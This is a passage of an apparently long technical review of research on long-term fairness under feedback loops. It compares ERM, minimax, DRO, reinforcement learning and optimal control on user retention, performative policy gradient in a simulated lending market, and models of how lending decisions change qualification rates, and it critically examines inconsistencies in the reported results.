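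Most classifiers cannot fully reach the goal. Under the transition rule described earlier, a group's density settles only slightly above the classifier's accuracy on that group, so any unavoidable errors keep the density below 1. The goal is therefore more useful as a direction for improvement than as a threshold to meet.

A more familiar choice would be to ask for similar densities. *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* measures fairness by the variance of the groups' participation rates, which for two groups is a quarter of the squared gap. The paper uses this variance as a constraint on a separate objective, which may well penalise an empty platform. The variance alone would not penalise one, and a result below shows that this is a problem in practice.

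### The simulated users

The artificial dataset has two clusters of points in a plane, one for the majority group and one for the minority, and each point has one of two labels. The classifier draws a straight boundary, and tilting it to improve accuracy for one group lowers accuracy for the other.

The real datasets are Adult, which records people's income, age, education and other attributes, and COMPAS, the arrest records on which Zhai and colleagues tested DRO. Chen and colleagues split each dataset by gender and drew 1,000 people from each group. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds. In every experiment, "majority" means the group with more active users at the start, when its density is 0.6 and the minority's is 0.4.

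Simulated users leave under one of two rules. Under the one-error rule, a single wrong prediction drives a user away with high probability. Under the three-error rule, a user may leave once the classifier has misclassified them about three times. The paper describes these errors both as consecutive and as accumulated, but the difference is probably small, because a classifier that changes slowly will keep making the same mistake about the same person.

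In the formal model, each absent person has a small chance of joining, but in both simulators a group with more active users attracts more newcomers. For example, the code that Chen and colleagues printed with an earlier workshop version of the study calculates the number of newcomers by multiplying the number of active users by a rate that depends on the share who stayed. It then draws the newcomers at random from everyone inactive, including those who just left.

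A density of 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a group is satisfied. Suppose all 1,000 members are active, 100 leave after errors, and the newcomer rate is 15%. Up to 150 people could join, but there are only 100 vacancies, so the density returns to 1 before anyone measures it. On Adult, the majority finished with a density of 1.000 under all seven methods. Either every method classified the majority almost perfectly or, more plausibly, the people who left kept coming back.

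### The results

The table gives the minority's density in the final round, from a start of 0.4.

| Method | Synthetic, one error | Synthetic, three errors | Adult, one error | Adult, three errors | COMPAS, one error | COMPAS, three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.323 | 0.316 | 0.292 | 0.363 | 0.271 | 0.316 |
| Minimax | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.252 | 0.315 | 0.256 | 0.298 |
| DRO | 0.275 | 0.348 | 0.291 | 0.353 | 0.184 | 0.075 |
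| PG | 0.481 | 0.312 | 0.284 | 0.334 | 0.263 | 0.317 |
| TRPO | 0.645 | 0.327 | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.264 | 0.317 |
| PPO | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.257 | 0.317 |
| Optimal control | 0.920 | 0.471 | 0.318 | 0.397 | 0.274 | 0.317 |

Most of the evidence for planning is in the first column. The minority shrank under all three static methods but grew to 0.645 under TRPO and 0.920 under optimal control. The majority ended at 0.97 under optimal control, only slightly below the 1.0 it reached under ERM. PPO barely kept the minority at its starting level, so the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made a large difference here.

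Under the three-error rule, most of that advantage disappears. TRPO's lead over ERM falls from 0.322 to 0.011, PG and PPO end slightly below ERM, and DRO beats all three. Chen and colleagues describe the trends under the two rules as comparable. That fits optimal control, which ranks first under both, but hardly fits the reinforcement learners. A likely reason for their smaller advantage is that the state they observe leaves out each person's error count, so two populations can look identical although one is about to lose many of its members. The longer delay between an error and a departure also makes it harder to work out which prediction caused the departure.

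On Adult, the three reinforcement learners finish below ERM under both rules, by 0.007 or 0.008 under the one-error rule and by 0.029 under the three-error rule. Under each rule, their results agree to within 0.001, which is suspicious because PG, TRPO and PPO update a classifier in quite different ways and their results spread out widely on the synthetic data. They may all have found the same solution, or none of them may have moved far from where it started. The final densities alone are not enough to tell which happened.

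Optimal control has the highest minority density in five columns and ties for the highest in the sixth, but its lead over ERM is much smaller on Adult and COMPAS than on the synthetic data. The lead is 0.597 and 0.155 on the synthetic data, 0.026 and 0.034 on Adult, and 0.003 and 0.001 on COMPAS, where 0.001 is one person in a group of 1,000.

Minimax and DRO, the static methods designed to protect the worst-off, did worst. One of the two has the lowest minority density in every column, and minimax is below ERM in all six. The theory of the basic retention model, taken alone, would suggest the opposite.

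Most of these minorities shrank whatever the company did. Of the 42 results in the table, only five are above the starting density of 0.4, and all five come from the synthetic data. So on the real datasets, the comparison is between how quickly the minority shrinks under each method.

### Why the smallest gap can be the worst result

The final minority and majority densities on COMPAS under the one-error rule, and the gap between them, were as follows. The majority's density is the minority's plus the reported gap.

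| Method | Minority | Majority | Gap | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.271 | 0.793 | 0.522 | 0.770 |
| Minimax | 0.256 | 0.785 | 0.529 | 0.803 |
| DRO | 0.184 | 0.337 | 0.153 | 1.391 |
| PG | 0.263 | 0.698 | 0.435 | 0.848 |
| TRPO | 0.264 | 0.753 | 0.489 | 0.808 |
| PPO | 0.257 | 0.699 | 0.442 | 0.858 |
| Optimal control | 0.274 | 0.790 | 0.516 | 0.764 |

DRO has by far the smallest gap because it drove away users from both groups. The simulated service began with 1,000 active users and ended with about 521 under DRO and about 1,064 under ERM. An auditor who checked only the gap would rank DRO first and PG above ERM, even though both groups are smaller under PG than under ERM.

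The gap started at 0.2 and ended below that level only twice in the whole study. DRO's result here was one of those cases, and it has the worst score of all 42 (1.391). The other was optimal control's result on the synthetic data with the one-error rule, and it has the best score (0.06).

The starting densities of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to a score of 0.714. All seven methods in this table, including optimal control, end with a higher score, which means the population was worse off than at the start by the study's own measure.

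Chen and colleagues attribute the similar results of optimal control and the reinforcement learners on COMPAS to a smaller disparity in representation between the genders in that dataset. But they drew 1,000 people per group and set the same starting densities for COMPAS as for Adult, so representation was equal by design. The explanation could still hold if they mean that one classifier fits both genders about equally well or badly. The final gaps do not suggest that the groups fared alike. Under the three-error rule, optimal control ended with a gap of 0.683 on COMPAS, compared with 0.603 on Adult.

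### Errors in the reported numbers

The tables have no error bars, although they could have been computed from the five seeds. A rough calculation helps judge which differences are larger than noise. If each of 1,000 people were independently active with probability 0.29, the average density over five runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.006, and the difference between two methods would have a standard deviation of about 0.009. The real noise could be smaller, because correctly classified users nearly always stay, or larger, because training is also random.

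By that yardstick, chance could easily explain both the reinforcement learners' deficit on Adult under the one-error rule and optimal control's lead on COMPAS. The 0.029 deficit under the three-error rule and optimal control's lead on Adult under the one-error rule are each about three times the yardstick. The differences between ERM, TRPO and optimal control in the first column are far too large for this kind of noise to explain.

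Some of the numbers also contradict each other:

- The text gives the minority's final density on Adult under optimal control and the three-error rule as 0.81, but the table has 0.397. The table is almost certainly right, since its gap (0.603) and score (0.462) both match 0.397, while a density of 0.81 would give a score of about 0.11. The workshop version has exactly 0.81 for this experiment with different settings, so the figure is probably a leftover.
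- On COMPAS under the three-error rule, PG has a minority density of 0.317 and a gap of 0.863. The majority's density would have to be 1.18, which is impossible. TRPO and PPO both have a gap of 0.683, so two digits may have changed places, although PG's score points to a gap nearer 0.64.
- On the synthetic data under the three-error rule, TRPO's score is 0.434. A minority density of 0.327 gives a score of at least 0.559 even if the entire majority is active, and averaging over seeds can only raise it.

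The third contradiction matters most for the comparison. If TRPO's score is right and its density is wrong, the minority ended at about 0.42 or higher, which would put TRPO well ahead of ERM, but if the density is right, the two are nearly tied. It is therefore unclear whether any of the reinforcement learners beat ERM under the three-error rule. DRO's score in the same experiment is also too low for its density, by a smaller amount.

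### What optimal control could see

The static methods (ERM, minimax and DRO) train on active users only. In the workshop version, Chen and colleagues gave the optimal control method a holdout set of users whose features were all visible, whether or not they were active, and the printed code evaluates each candidate classifier on everyone in that set. The later version also defines the optimal control method's performance measure over a group's whole distribution. Optimal control could therefore learn what inactive users were like, information the static methods lacked.

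The reinforcement learners had a weaker version of the same advantage. They trained on many simulated histories, each starting with a new random draw of active users, so users driven away in one history could reappear in the next.

This makes it hard to attribute optimal control's lead to planning alone. The obvious missing test is to run minimax training on the same holdout set, so that it too could measure each group's risk on absent users.

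The workshop version included a "greedy" planner that uses the same model of the population as optimal control but looks only one round ahead, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the longer horizon. On the synthetic data, with starting densities of 0.7 and 0.3, full planning beat the greedy planner under the one-error rule, but the two performed comparably under the three-error rule. On COMPAS, the two also performed comparably under both rules. Chen and colleagues attribute this to smoother dynamics, in which the population changes slowly enough for a one-round view to be adequate. The later study has no greedy planner, so we can't tell how much of the 0.920 came from the longer horizon.

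In another demonstration of foresight, Chen and colleagues added a large number of minority users at round 50 and let optimal control plan for the change. In the rounds before it, optimal control tilted the boundary less towards the minority than it otherwise would have, because more minority users were coming. Chen and colleagues state that the existing baselines cannot make this adjustment. This is clearly true of the static methods, but a reinforcement learner trained in the modified simulator could in principle learn it if it knew which round it was in.

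### How much the settings matter

The two versions of the study report conflicting results for minimax training. In the workshop version, on synthetic data under the one-error rule, ERM took the majority to 1.0 and the minority to 0.53 by round 100, while minimax took the majority to 0.9 and the minority to 0.76. Chen and colleagues presented this as minimax successfully reducing the disparity. In the later version, minimax left the minority at 0.224, compared with 0.323 under ERM.

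The new starting densities do not explain the reversal. The minority starts at 0.4 instead of 0.3 and the majority at 0.6 instead of 0.7, which should help the minority under any method. Yet ERM's result for the minority fell from 0.53 to 0.323, so some other change in the data or the users must have lowered it.

Optimal control's results on Adult also changed. In the workshop version, with 3,000 people per group and starting densities of 0.7 and 0.5, the minority's density grew to 0.78 under the one-error rule. In the later version, it shrank from 0.4 to 0.318. The same method on the same dataset can therefore make the minority grow or slowly shrink, depending on settings that have little to do with whether a method is static or dynamics-aware.

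The code printed with the workshop version also contains a mistake. It defines one probability that a user leaves after a correct prediction and another that a user stays after a wrong one, but it uses the second in both cases. This hardly matters if both probabilities are small, and the published results may come from a corrected version.

Chen's doctoral dissertation, *Self-Healing Robust and Fair Neural Networks via Optimal Control* (2024), has a chapter on the same approach and lists the longer paper as under submission. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

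### Why DRO worked in 2018 and failed in 2023

In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, DRO kept accuracy at about 80%, while ERM eventually failed one group. In Chen and colleagues' synthetic experiment with the one-error rule, DRO did worse than ERM. Both simulations have two clusters of points and a straight boundary, and in both, errors cause users to leave. They differ in what happens to the users who leave and to those who replace them.

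| | 2018 simulation | 2023 simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 1,000 per group in every round | More when more of the group is active |
| Source of newcomers | An unlimited supply of new people | A fixed pool that includes everyone who left |
| Who leaves | A share of the group equal to its error rate | The individuals the classifier got wrong |
| Training data | A fresh random sample of each group | The users who are currently active |

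What follows is a reading of the two set-ups. To test it, someone would have to change these features one at a time.

Constant arrivals protect a small group in the 2018 simulation, and the guarantee for DRO also depends on them. In the earlier example, a group that supplied half of all newcomers needed a retention rate of 0.75 to keep its share of users above 0.2. If arrivals are instead proportional to the number of active users, the group's share of newcomers falls along with its share of users. When both are close to 0.2, the guarantee requires a retention rate close to 0.9, the maximum for any group in that example.

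The training data matter at least as much. In the 2023 simulation, the minority's measured losses are too low because the users whom the classifier gets wrong have left. The 2018 simulation avoids this by drawing fresh samples. Once the majority's density is at or near 1, nearly all its members are active, including those the classifier gets wrong. A method that focuses on the highest losses may then find most of them in the majority, which would explain why both minimax and DRO end below ERM.

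Re-entry partly helps DRO. The inactive pool consists largely of people an earlier classifier misjudged, so newcomers from that pool bring hard cases back into the training data. But a small group attracts few newcomers, and under the one-error rule most of them leave again after one round if the classifier still misjudges them.

The size of DRO's ball seems a less likely cause. Chen and colleagues set the radius from the group's participation density, whereas Hashimoto and colleagues use its share of the data. Chen and colleagues' formula gives a radius of about 7 at the final synthetic densities of 0.99 and 0.275. A radius of 3.6 is enough to cover the minority, which makes up about 22% of active users.

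The three-error rule partly tests this reading, because misjudged users stay for a few more rounds and keep supplying data, which should help both DRO and minimax. On the synthetic data, DRO's density rises from 0.275 to 0.348 while ERM's hardly changes, but minimax's falls slightly, from 0.224 to 0.215. On COMPAS, DRO's density drops from 0.184 to 0.075, the lowest in the study. This drop may have a separate cause. Zhai and colleagues found that DRO was unstable and less accurate than ERM on COMPAS even without a feedback loop, apparently because of outliers in the data.

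The workshop result for minimax is harder to explain this way. The static methods there also trained only on active users, yet minimax left the minority far better off than ERM did. So a static method doesn't always fail when it loses the hard cases. The outcome may depend on how many members the minority loses in the first few rounds, before retraining can respond.

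## Does it help to give the learner a model of how people respond?

Optimal control had or tied for the highest minority density in every experiment above. It uses a small model of the population to calculate how changing the classifier in any round would alter the final densities, rather than learning about retention by trial and error.

### A small model of a large population

The simulator tracks 2,000 people one by one. Chen and colleagues plan with a "surrogate retention system" that tracks only one number per group, its participation density:

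next density = join rate × (1 − density) + stay rate × density

The join rate is the share of absent people who become active, and the stay rate is the share of active people who remain active. Both fall as the classifier's loss on the group rises, and their parameters can be fitted to data. The model's form comes from population biology, where the two rates describe births and survival.

This formula requires the loss on a group's active users, but the model tracks only how many users are active, not which ones. Drawing them at random would make the model noisy, so Chen and colleagues use the worst-case loss from DRO over a ball around the group's whole distribution, with radius (1/density − 1)². The radius is 0 at a density of 1, where the loss is the ordinary group risk, and 2.25 at a density of 0.4, where the same classifier has a higher loss. The predicted densities are never higher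 than those the same system would predict from the group's average loss.

The model is therefore pessimistic. It treats the active users of a sparse group as the people with the highest losses, whereas in the simulator the people with the highest losses leave.

### Pricing each density by its effect on the outcome

The planner then applies Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory that gives conditions for the best sequence of choices. It starts with a provisional classifier for each round and repeats three steps:

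1. **Forward pass.** Run the model from the starting densities and record the density of each group in every round.
2. **Backward pass.** Give each final density a price, which is the change in the final score per unit of density. Then move back one round at a time, multiplying each price by the effect of that round's density on the next.
3. **Update.** For each round, choose the classifier that maximises the sum of next-round densities times their prices, minus a penalty for moving far from the previous classifier.

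The penalty is a KL divergence, as in TRPO. In an invented example, a group's stay rate equals the classifier's accuracy on that group, its join rate is a quarter of that accuracy, and the score after two rounds is the sum of the logarithms of the densities. The provisional classifiers are 90% accurate on group 1 and 70% accurate on group 2 in both rounds.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Density at the start | 0.600 | 0.400 |
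| Density after round 1 | 0.630 | 0.385 |
| Density after round 2 | 0.650 | 0.377 |
| Price of density after round 2 | 1.54 | 2.65 |
| Price of density after round 1 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| Value of one point of accuracy in round 1 | 0.0073 | 0.0077 |
| Value of one point of accuracy in round 2 | 0.0111 | 0.0143 |

Giving up a point of accuracy on group 1 is worthwhile if it gains at least 0.95 points on group 2 in round 1, or at least 0.78 points in round 2. The threshold is higher in round 1 because an early gain in density partly fades before the end, and it fades faster in group 2, whose users are more likely to leave. The planner would therefore favor group 2 more in the second classifier than in the first.

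One forward and one backward pass give a direction of improvement for every round's classifier. The model is deterministic, so this direction has none of policy gradient's sampling noise. Unlike policy gradient, the planner also uses the correct labels directly, because the loss in the model depends on them. It can therefore calculate which way to move the boundary for a misclassified user.

The method produces a plan for one set of starting densities, so a company that starts with different densities has to solve the problem again. Chen and colleagues also expect the computation to become a burden for large models. The score is based only on the final densities, so a plan may serve a group badly during the run, and they propose adding a penalty for that.

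### Putting the response into the policy gradient

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds a model of how people respond to policy gradient. The ordinary derivation leaves out people's reactions, which is a mistake if they react to the policy as a whole. For example, members of a group may stop applying for loans because they have heard that the bank rejects most people like them.

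In such a setting, each policy has its own rewards and its own transition probabilities. The gradient then has three parts:

- the ordinary policy gradient;
- the direct change in the rewards as the policy changes;
- the change in the log probability of each transition, multiplied by the future reward that follows it.

The third part favours policies that make good transitions more likely. To calculate the second and third parts, the learner needs a differentiable model of how rewards and transitions depend on the policy. In Basu and colleagues' loan example, the model is a formula in which the population's average credit score moves part of the way each round towards a level set by the bank's approval rate.

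An earlier paper, *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2023), proved that repeated retraining reaches a performatively stable policy under reasonable assumptions about the transitions, but that policy may not be optimal. In simulations, performative policy gradient obtained more reward than two methods that aim for stability.

Its guarantee is weaker than it sounds. For one class of problems, the method is guaranteed to come within ε + 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, and 1/(1 − γ) is 100. Ignoring constants, the guarantee therefore allows a shortfall of half the possible range.

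### A lending simulator in which applicants react

*Simulating Eutopia* compares ordinary and performative policy gradient in Eutopia, a simulated lending market of 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Starting wealth is based on the Adult income data, and the men start $13,200 richer on average. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's wealth by 17% of the amount lent. A default or a refusal leaves it unchanged, so a loan can never harm a borrower, whereas it can in Liu and colleagues' model. Default risk falls from 25% for the poorest members of each group to 5% for the richest, and the lender breaks even at a risk of about 15.3%.

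The groups' behaviour depends on past lending. A group applies more often when it is wealthier than the population average, and each approval briefly raises its application rate, so a small lead grows over time. If the lender approves everyone, the men's wealth grows about ten times as fast as the women's, and the gap reaches 3,263.

Both learners trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps and then lent for 3,000 more while they continued to learn. The researchers repeated every run with ten random seeds. In each episode, the performative learner ran a simplified copy of the simulator, which tracks the groups' average wealth and application rates. Because every step of this copy is differentiable, the learner could calculate how each approval probability would affect all later rewards, much like the backward pass in optimal control. This learner won, but its gradient came from the simulator's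 own rules, which a real bank would not have.

### How large the advantage is

When the goal included a penalty on the wealth gap, performative policy gradient ended with a gap of 46.5 and a profit of 4.9 million. Ordinary policy gradient ended with a gap of 745, in the women's favour, and a profit of 0.37 million. These figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers fixed the performative learner's fairness weight at 1.87 but let the ordinary learner's weight adjust automatically during the run. When both weights adjusted automatically, the performative learner's gap was 72 and its profit was 1.30 million.

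The performative learner's gap of 72 understates the gap in individual runs because it compares averages over the ten runs, so runs in which men finished ahead offset runs in which women did. Ignoring direction, the gap in a single run averaged 252. The ordinary learner's gap varied far more, with a standard deviation of 1,288 between runs, so its average of 745 has a standard error of about 407. The performative learner was clearly more consistent, but ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how much smaller its gap is.

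The study tested six goals, three about wealth and three about approval rates among creditworthy applicants. It also tested soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method with a critic and no model of how people respond. The table shows the final wealth gap and the profit in millions. All results in it use self-adjusting fairness weights.

| Goal, besides profit | Ordinary PG: gap | Profit | Performative PG: gap | Profit | SAC: gap | Profit |
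|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wealth gap | 745 | 0.37 | 72 | 1.30 | 8 | 5.26 |
| Wealth of the poorer group | 3,190 | 1.10 | 3,082 | 1.27 | 1,074 | 5.44 |
| Total wealth | 3,170 | 1.10 | 1,956 | 4.72 | 1,517 | 6.91 |
| Equal approval rates | 3,155 | 1.13 | 1,087 | 7.44 | 1,511 | 7.04 |
| Higher approval rate for the worse-treated group | 3,177 | 1.11 | 208 | 6.71 | 1,509 | 7.03 |
| Higher approval rates in total | 3,116 | 1.12 | 535 | 6.76 | 1,516 | 7.04 |

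Performative policy gradient beat ordinary policy gradient on both measures in every row. It also came closer to equal growth in the two groups' wealth for all six goals. On a fourth measure, the difference between the groups' approval rates, ordinary policy gradient did better for four of the six goals, but only because it approved nearly everyone.

The advantage almost disappears when the goal is the wealth of the poorer group. The two learners produced nearly mirror-image populations, with a gap of 3,082 in favour of women under the performative learner and 3,190 in favour of men under the other. Men's wealth grew 0.10 times as fast as women's under the first and 10.2 times as fast under the second. The study counts 0.10 as much closer to 1, although in both cases one group's wealth grew about ten times as fast as the other's. The performative learner had settled on approving everyone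 by about episode 1,000, when the women were ahead, and their lead then snowballed.

SAC is the more serious problem for the claim that the response model makes the difference. It had a smaller gap and a higher profit than performative policy gradient for all three wealth goals. Its gap of 8 and profit of 5.26 million also beat the version with the hand-fixed weight, though differences between runs may have partly cancelled out in that gap too. Performative policy gradient had smaller gaps for the three approval-rate goals, at similar profits.

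The researchers left SAC out of their main comparison because it settled on nearly the same credit cut-off for most goals, so its results are of little use for comparing the effects of different goals. That is a reasonable ground for excluding it from a study of goals, but it isn't evidence that a learner needs a response model.

Ordinary policy gradient seems to have failed at the more basic task of picking out the safer applicants, which requires no knowledge of how the population reacts. With profit as the only goal, it earned 1.09 million, about the same as approving everyone (1.13 million), while the performative learner earned 7.50 million. Ordinary policy gradient gave all of the roughly dozen applicants in a step the same score, based on the whole step's reward, so the score carried little information about which loan had lost money. The performative learner used its copy of the simulator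 to calculate the expected profit on each applicant separately.

The two learners also trained in different versions of Eutopia. Only the ordinary learner's version reset everyone's wealth at the start of each episode. So the comparison varies the gradient, the credit given to each decision and the training environment at the same time.

The highest profit, 8.96 million, came from a fixed rule that was given each applicant's default risk and approved any loan with a positive expected profit. The rule did not account for any effects beyond the current loan. Its wealth gap was 1,517.

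### Equal approval rates and a shrinking pool of applicants

Under equal opportunity, the performative learner soon approved creditworthy men and women at similar rates. The fairness weight then dropped to its minimum, and the learner optimized almost entirely for profit. The men had started out wealthier, so they applied more, received more loans and pulled further ahead.

With the penalty on unequal approval rates, the share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked early, at no more than 7%, then fell to 1.8%, while the men's share rose to 12%. Over the deployment, men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, although the lender approved 65% of applications from each group. About a fifth of the women and a quarter of the men never received a loan. Women still applied, but the penalty could not reflect the decline in their applications because it compares approval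 rates only among people who apply.

The response model did not prevent this. The learner's gradient accounted for women applying less, but its objective penalised this only through lost profit. When the objective penalised the wealth gap instead, everyone received at least one loan, and men averaged 243 loans and women 227.

### Measuring the response instead of modelling it

A company can also measure how people react to small changes in the current classifier, without building a full model. *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* develops this idea for a service where each group's participation rate depends on the service's accuracy for that group. The company wants to maximize correct predictions for the people who use the service while keeping the variance of the groups' participation rates below a limit.

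The paper illustrates the problem with an S-shaped participation curve, on which half of a group takes part when accuracy is 62%. The last two columns below show the value, per potential user, of a small gain in accuracy, first with participation held fixed and then counting the people the gain attracts.

| Accuracy on the group | Participation | Value with participation fixed | Value including new participants |
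|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83% | 0.83 | 2.79 |
| 62% | 50% | 0.50 | 3.60 |
| 50% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.85 |

A company that treats participation as fixed would rather improve service for the group with 70% accuracy than for the group with 62%. If it also counts the people who would join, it prefers to improve service for the 62% group. The group with 50% accuracy comes last either way, because a small improvement would bring in few of its members. Accounting for how people respond is therefore not enough to protect a group that has almost disappeared, so the limit on the variance has to do that.

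A static method cannot enforce this limit by following gradients. If it treats participation as fixed, changing the classifier appears to have no effect on the participation gap, so the gradient of the gap is zero.

The proposed method, constrained projected gradient, works as follows:

1. The company tries small random variations of its current policy on different users, as in an A/B test. From the results it estimates how total loss and the variance would change with the accuracy on each group.
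2. If the variance is above the limit, the next policy must reduce the excess by at least a set fraction, according to these estimates.
3. Among the nearby policies that meet this condition, the company picks the one with the best trade-off between lower loss and a small step.

If the steps are small enough, the method converges to a policy that stays within the limit and that no small permitted change can improve. A better policy may still exist further away. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the local slopes, a limit that some policy can meet, and a measure of disparity with no false minima. It also assumes that a given accuracy always produces the same participation, whatever happened before, which rules out users who quit for good.

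The experiments used census records from Alabama and film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with simulated participation. Each experiment derived the achievable accuracies from 100 classifiers trained with different group weights, and ran each method for 30 steps. The new method reached a policy within the limit every time, while two alternatives rarely did. One ignored how people responded and ended with the largest disparity on one census task. The other counted the response in the loss but not in the disparity, and got stuck at an unfair policy.

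Neither alternative had a working fairness rule, so the experiments show what happens without one but not how the new method compares with the best static rule. One such rule, equalising loss across groups, would also have equalised participation if all groups reacted to accuracy in the same way. The simulations also gave the method exact slopes. Slopes estimated from real A/B tests would be noisy, so some steps could widen the gap. Even with exact slopes, disparity rose for a while in the experiment with three income groups.

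### When the model is wrong

In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2024) studied fitting a model of how people respond, which may be wrong, and then optimising as if it were right. They found that this can work far better than methods with no model, as long as the model is not too far off. Model-based methods learn quickly, but their speed depends on the model being correct.

Chen and colleagues prove that each update of their planner never makes the true outcome worse, provided the model can represent the true population. That condition can hold only approximately in their setting, because two populations with the same densities can contain different people and so react differently to the same classifier. They also prove that the model's error in predicting total reward is at most a constant times its average one-round error times γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 that last factor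 is 99, so small errors in each round can add up to a large one over a long plan.

The experiments partly test how the planner performs with a wrong model, because the hardest cases stay in the surrogate but leave in the simulator. Optimal control still did well on the synthetic data. But nobody varied the size of the mismatch, so it is unknown how much error the planner could tolerate.

Eutopia offers less evidence on this point. When the researchers doubled the strength of the population's response and retrained the learners, the performative learner's average gap rose from 252 to 1,201, although it stayed small in some runs. Halving or doubling the initial wealth gap also widened the final gap. These tests made the population harder to manage, but none gave the learner a model of the wrong population.

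The two speech recognisers from the first example show how a wrong model of users' reactions can mislead a planner. Recogniser A has error rates of 10% and 20% on the two accent groups, and B has 13% and 15%. If users leave at a rate equal to their group's error rate, B keeps the smallest group larger. But suppose the second group has few alternatives and leaves at only half that rate. The two groups then settle at 10β users each under A, and at about 7.7β and 13.3β under B. A planner that assumes both groups react to errors in the same way picks B, which makes the smallest group about 23% smaller than under A.

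Minimax training also picks B, so a company that uses it to protect the smallest group relies on the same wrong assumption, even without an explicit model. Trying both recognisers on a sample of each group would show the difference in departure rates, if the trial ran long enough for people to leave.

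## Do the results carry over when decisions change who qualifies?

Most of the evidence so far concerns users who leave. Lenders, employers and colleges can change a group's qualification rate even if no one leaves, because their decisions affect whether people later meet the standard. A classifier that is too lenient or too strict may therefore lead to fewer qualified applicants later.

### How acceptance raises or lowers a qualification rate

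Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, describe this with four probabilities for each group. Each one is the chance of being qualified in the next round, for a person who is qualified or unqualified now and whom the lender accepts or refuses. The group's rate then follows

next rate = g₀ × (1 − rate) + g₁ × rate

where g₀ is the share of unqualified members who become qualified and g₁ is the share of qualified members who remain so. Both depend on the classifier, because they average over accepted and refused people.

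Acceptance can raise or lower these shares. A loan may give someone the means to become or stay creditworthy, which Zhang, Tu and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. It may also give the person less reason to make an effort, which they call "lack of motivation".

Suppose that an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 30% after a loan and 10% after a refusal, and that a qualified person remains qualified with probability 90% after a loan and 70% after a refusal. A strict lender, which accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants, brings the group's long-run qualification rate to 50%. A lenient lender, which accepts 90% and 40%, brings it to 60%. If the probabilities are swapped, so that a loan lowers each chance by 20 points relative to a refusal, the strict lender still brings the rate to 50%, but the lenient one brings it to only 44%.

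A fairness rule that makes a lender more lenient with a disadvantaged group can help that group or hold it back. Zhang, Tu and colleagues found that the same rule, imposed on a myopic lender, can have opposite long-run effects in different settings. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the researchers also found rare cases where the groups would have become equal without the rule, but it disrupted this. In some of their simulations with COMPAS data, qualification rates oscillated instead of settling.

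### Why a gap can persist between identical groups

Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, consider groups that differ only in their starting qualification rates. People decide whether to become qualified by copying others in their own group, and they copy a choice more often if it is common and has paid off. This leads to the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing traits:

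next rate = rate × W₁ / [rate × W₁ + (1 − rate) × W₀]

W₁ is the average payoff to qualified people, and W₀ is the average payoff to unqualified people. Each average depends on how many of those people the bank accepts. In one of Raab and Liu's simulations, a qualified person gets 1.0 if accepted and 0.5 if refused, while an unqualified person gets 5.5 if accepted and 0.1 if refused. The table shows one round with these payoffs at two possible thresholds.

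| Threshold | Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people accepted | W₁ | W₀ | Group at 40% moves to | Group at 60% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69% | 7% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 55% | 73% |
| Lenient | 93% | 31% | 0.97 | 1.77 | 27% | 45% |

The lenient threshold lowers both rates because it makes getting a loan without qualifying an attractive bet.

The gap persists because the same W₁ and W₀ apply to both groups. The equation multiplies each group's odds (the qualified share divided by the unqualified share) by W₁/W₀, so the ratio of their odds never changes. Here it is 2.25 before and after the round, whichever threshold the bank uses.

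Qualification rates stop changing when W₁ equals W₀. If more people then qualify, the bank lowers its threshold, the advantage of qualifying shrinks, and the overall rate falls back. The bank's single threshold depends only on the overall rate, so this process determines that rate but not the gap between groups. Two equally large groups could settle at 40% and 60%, or at 10% and 90%, with the same overall rate of 50%. Raab and Liu prove that a population that starts with a gap and approaches such an equilibrium always keeps a gap.

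Equalised odds does not help in this model because qualified people have the same distribution of credit scores in every group, and so do unqualified people, so any single threshold satisfies the rule. Statistical parity did worse in simulation, leading to what the economists Coate and Loury called a "patronizing equilibrium", in which the bank accepts many members of a group although few of them are qualified.

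Two other policies did close the gap. One gives each group its own profit-maximising threshold, with no fairness rule, and in the simulation the groups separately converged to the same rate. The other is a feedback rule that shifts each group's threshold slightly, in proportion to the current gap. Raab and Liu's formula raises the threshold for the less qualified group because, near the equilibrium, a stricter threshold encourages more people to become qualified. The rule therefore closes the gap by treating the less qualified group more harshly at first, although the bank can lower all thresholds at the same time so that nobody loses a loan they would otherwise have received.

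Neither policy searches over future rounds. Separate thresholds are entirely myopic, and the feedback rule needs only the group sizes and current rates, though deriving it required an analysis of the dynamics. The result also depends on the assumption that groups never copy each other. Raab and Liu consider this their weakest assumption and expect that even a little exchange between groups would close the gap.

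### Planning against four myopic baselines

*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) tested reinforcement learning on populations that follow the replicator equation. The state is the make-up of two groups, and the action is a pair of acceptance thresholds, one per group. Each round produces a loss and a disparity, both between 0 and 1. The learner must minimise total loss over a fixed number of rounds while keeping total disparity below a limit. Over 150 rounds, a limit of 15 would allow an average disparity of 0.1, and the learner could incur most of that total disparity early if doing so led to a population that is easier to treat equally.

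Yin and colleagues compared two learners with four baselines that look only at the current round:

- Myopic minimises the average loss.
- Myopic-Fair minimises a mix of average loss and disparity, with equal weights in the reported tests.
- Maxmin minimises the loss of the worse-served group, as minimax training does.
- Maxmin-Fair minimises a mix of that group's loss and disparity.

L-UCBFair, the learner with a guarantee, works in episodes of H rounds. In each episode it does the following:

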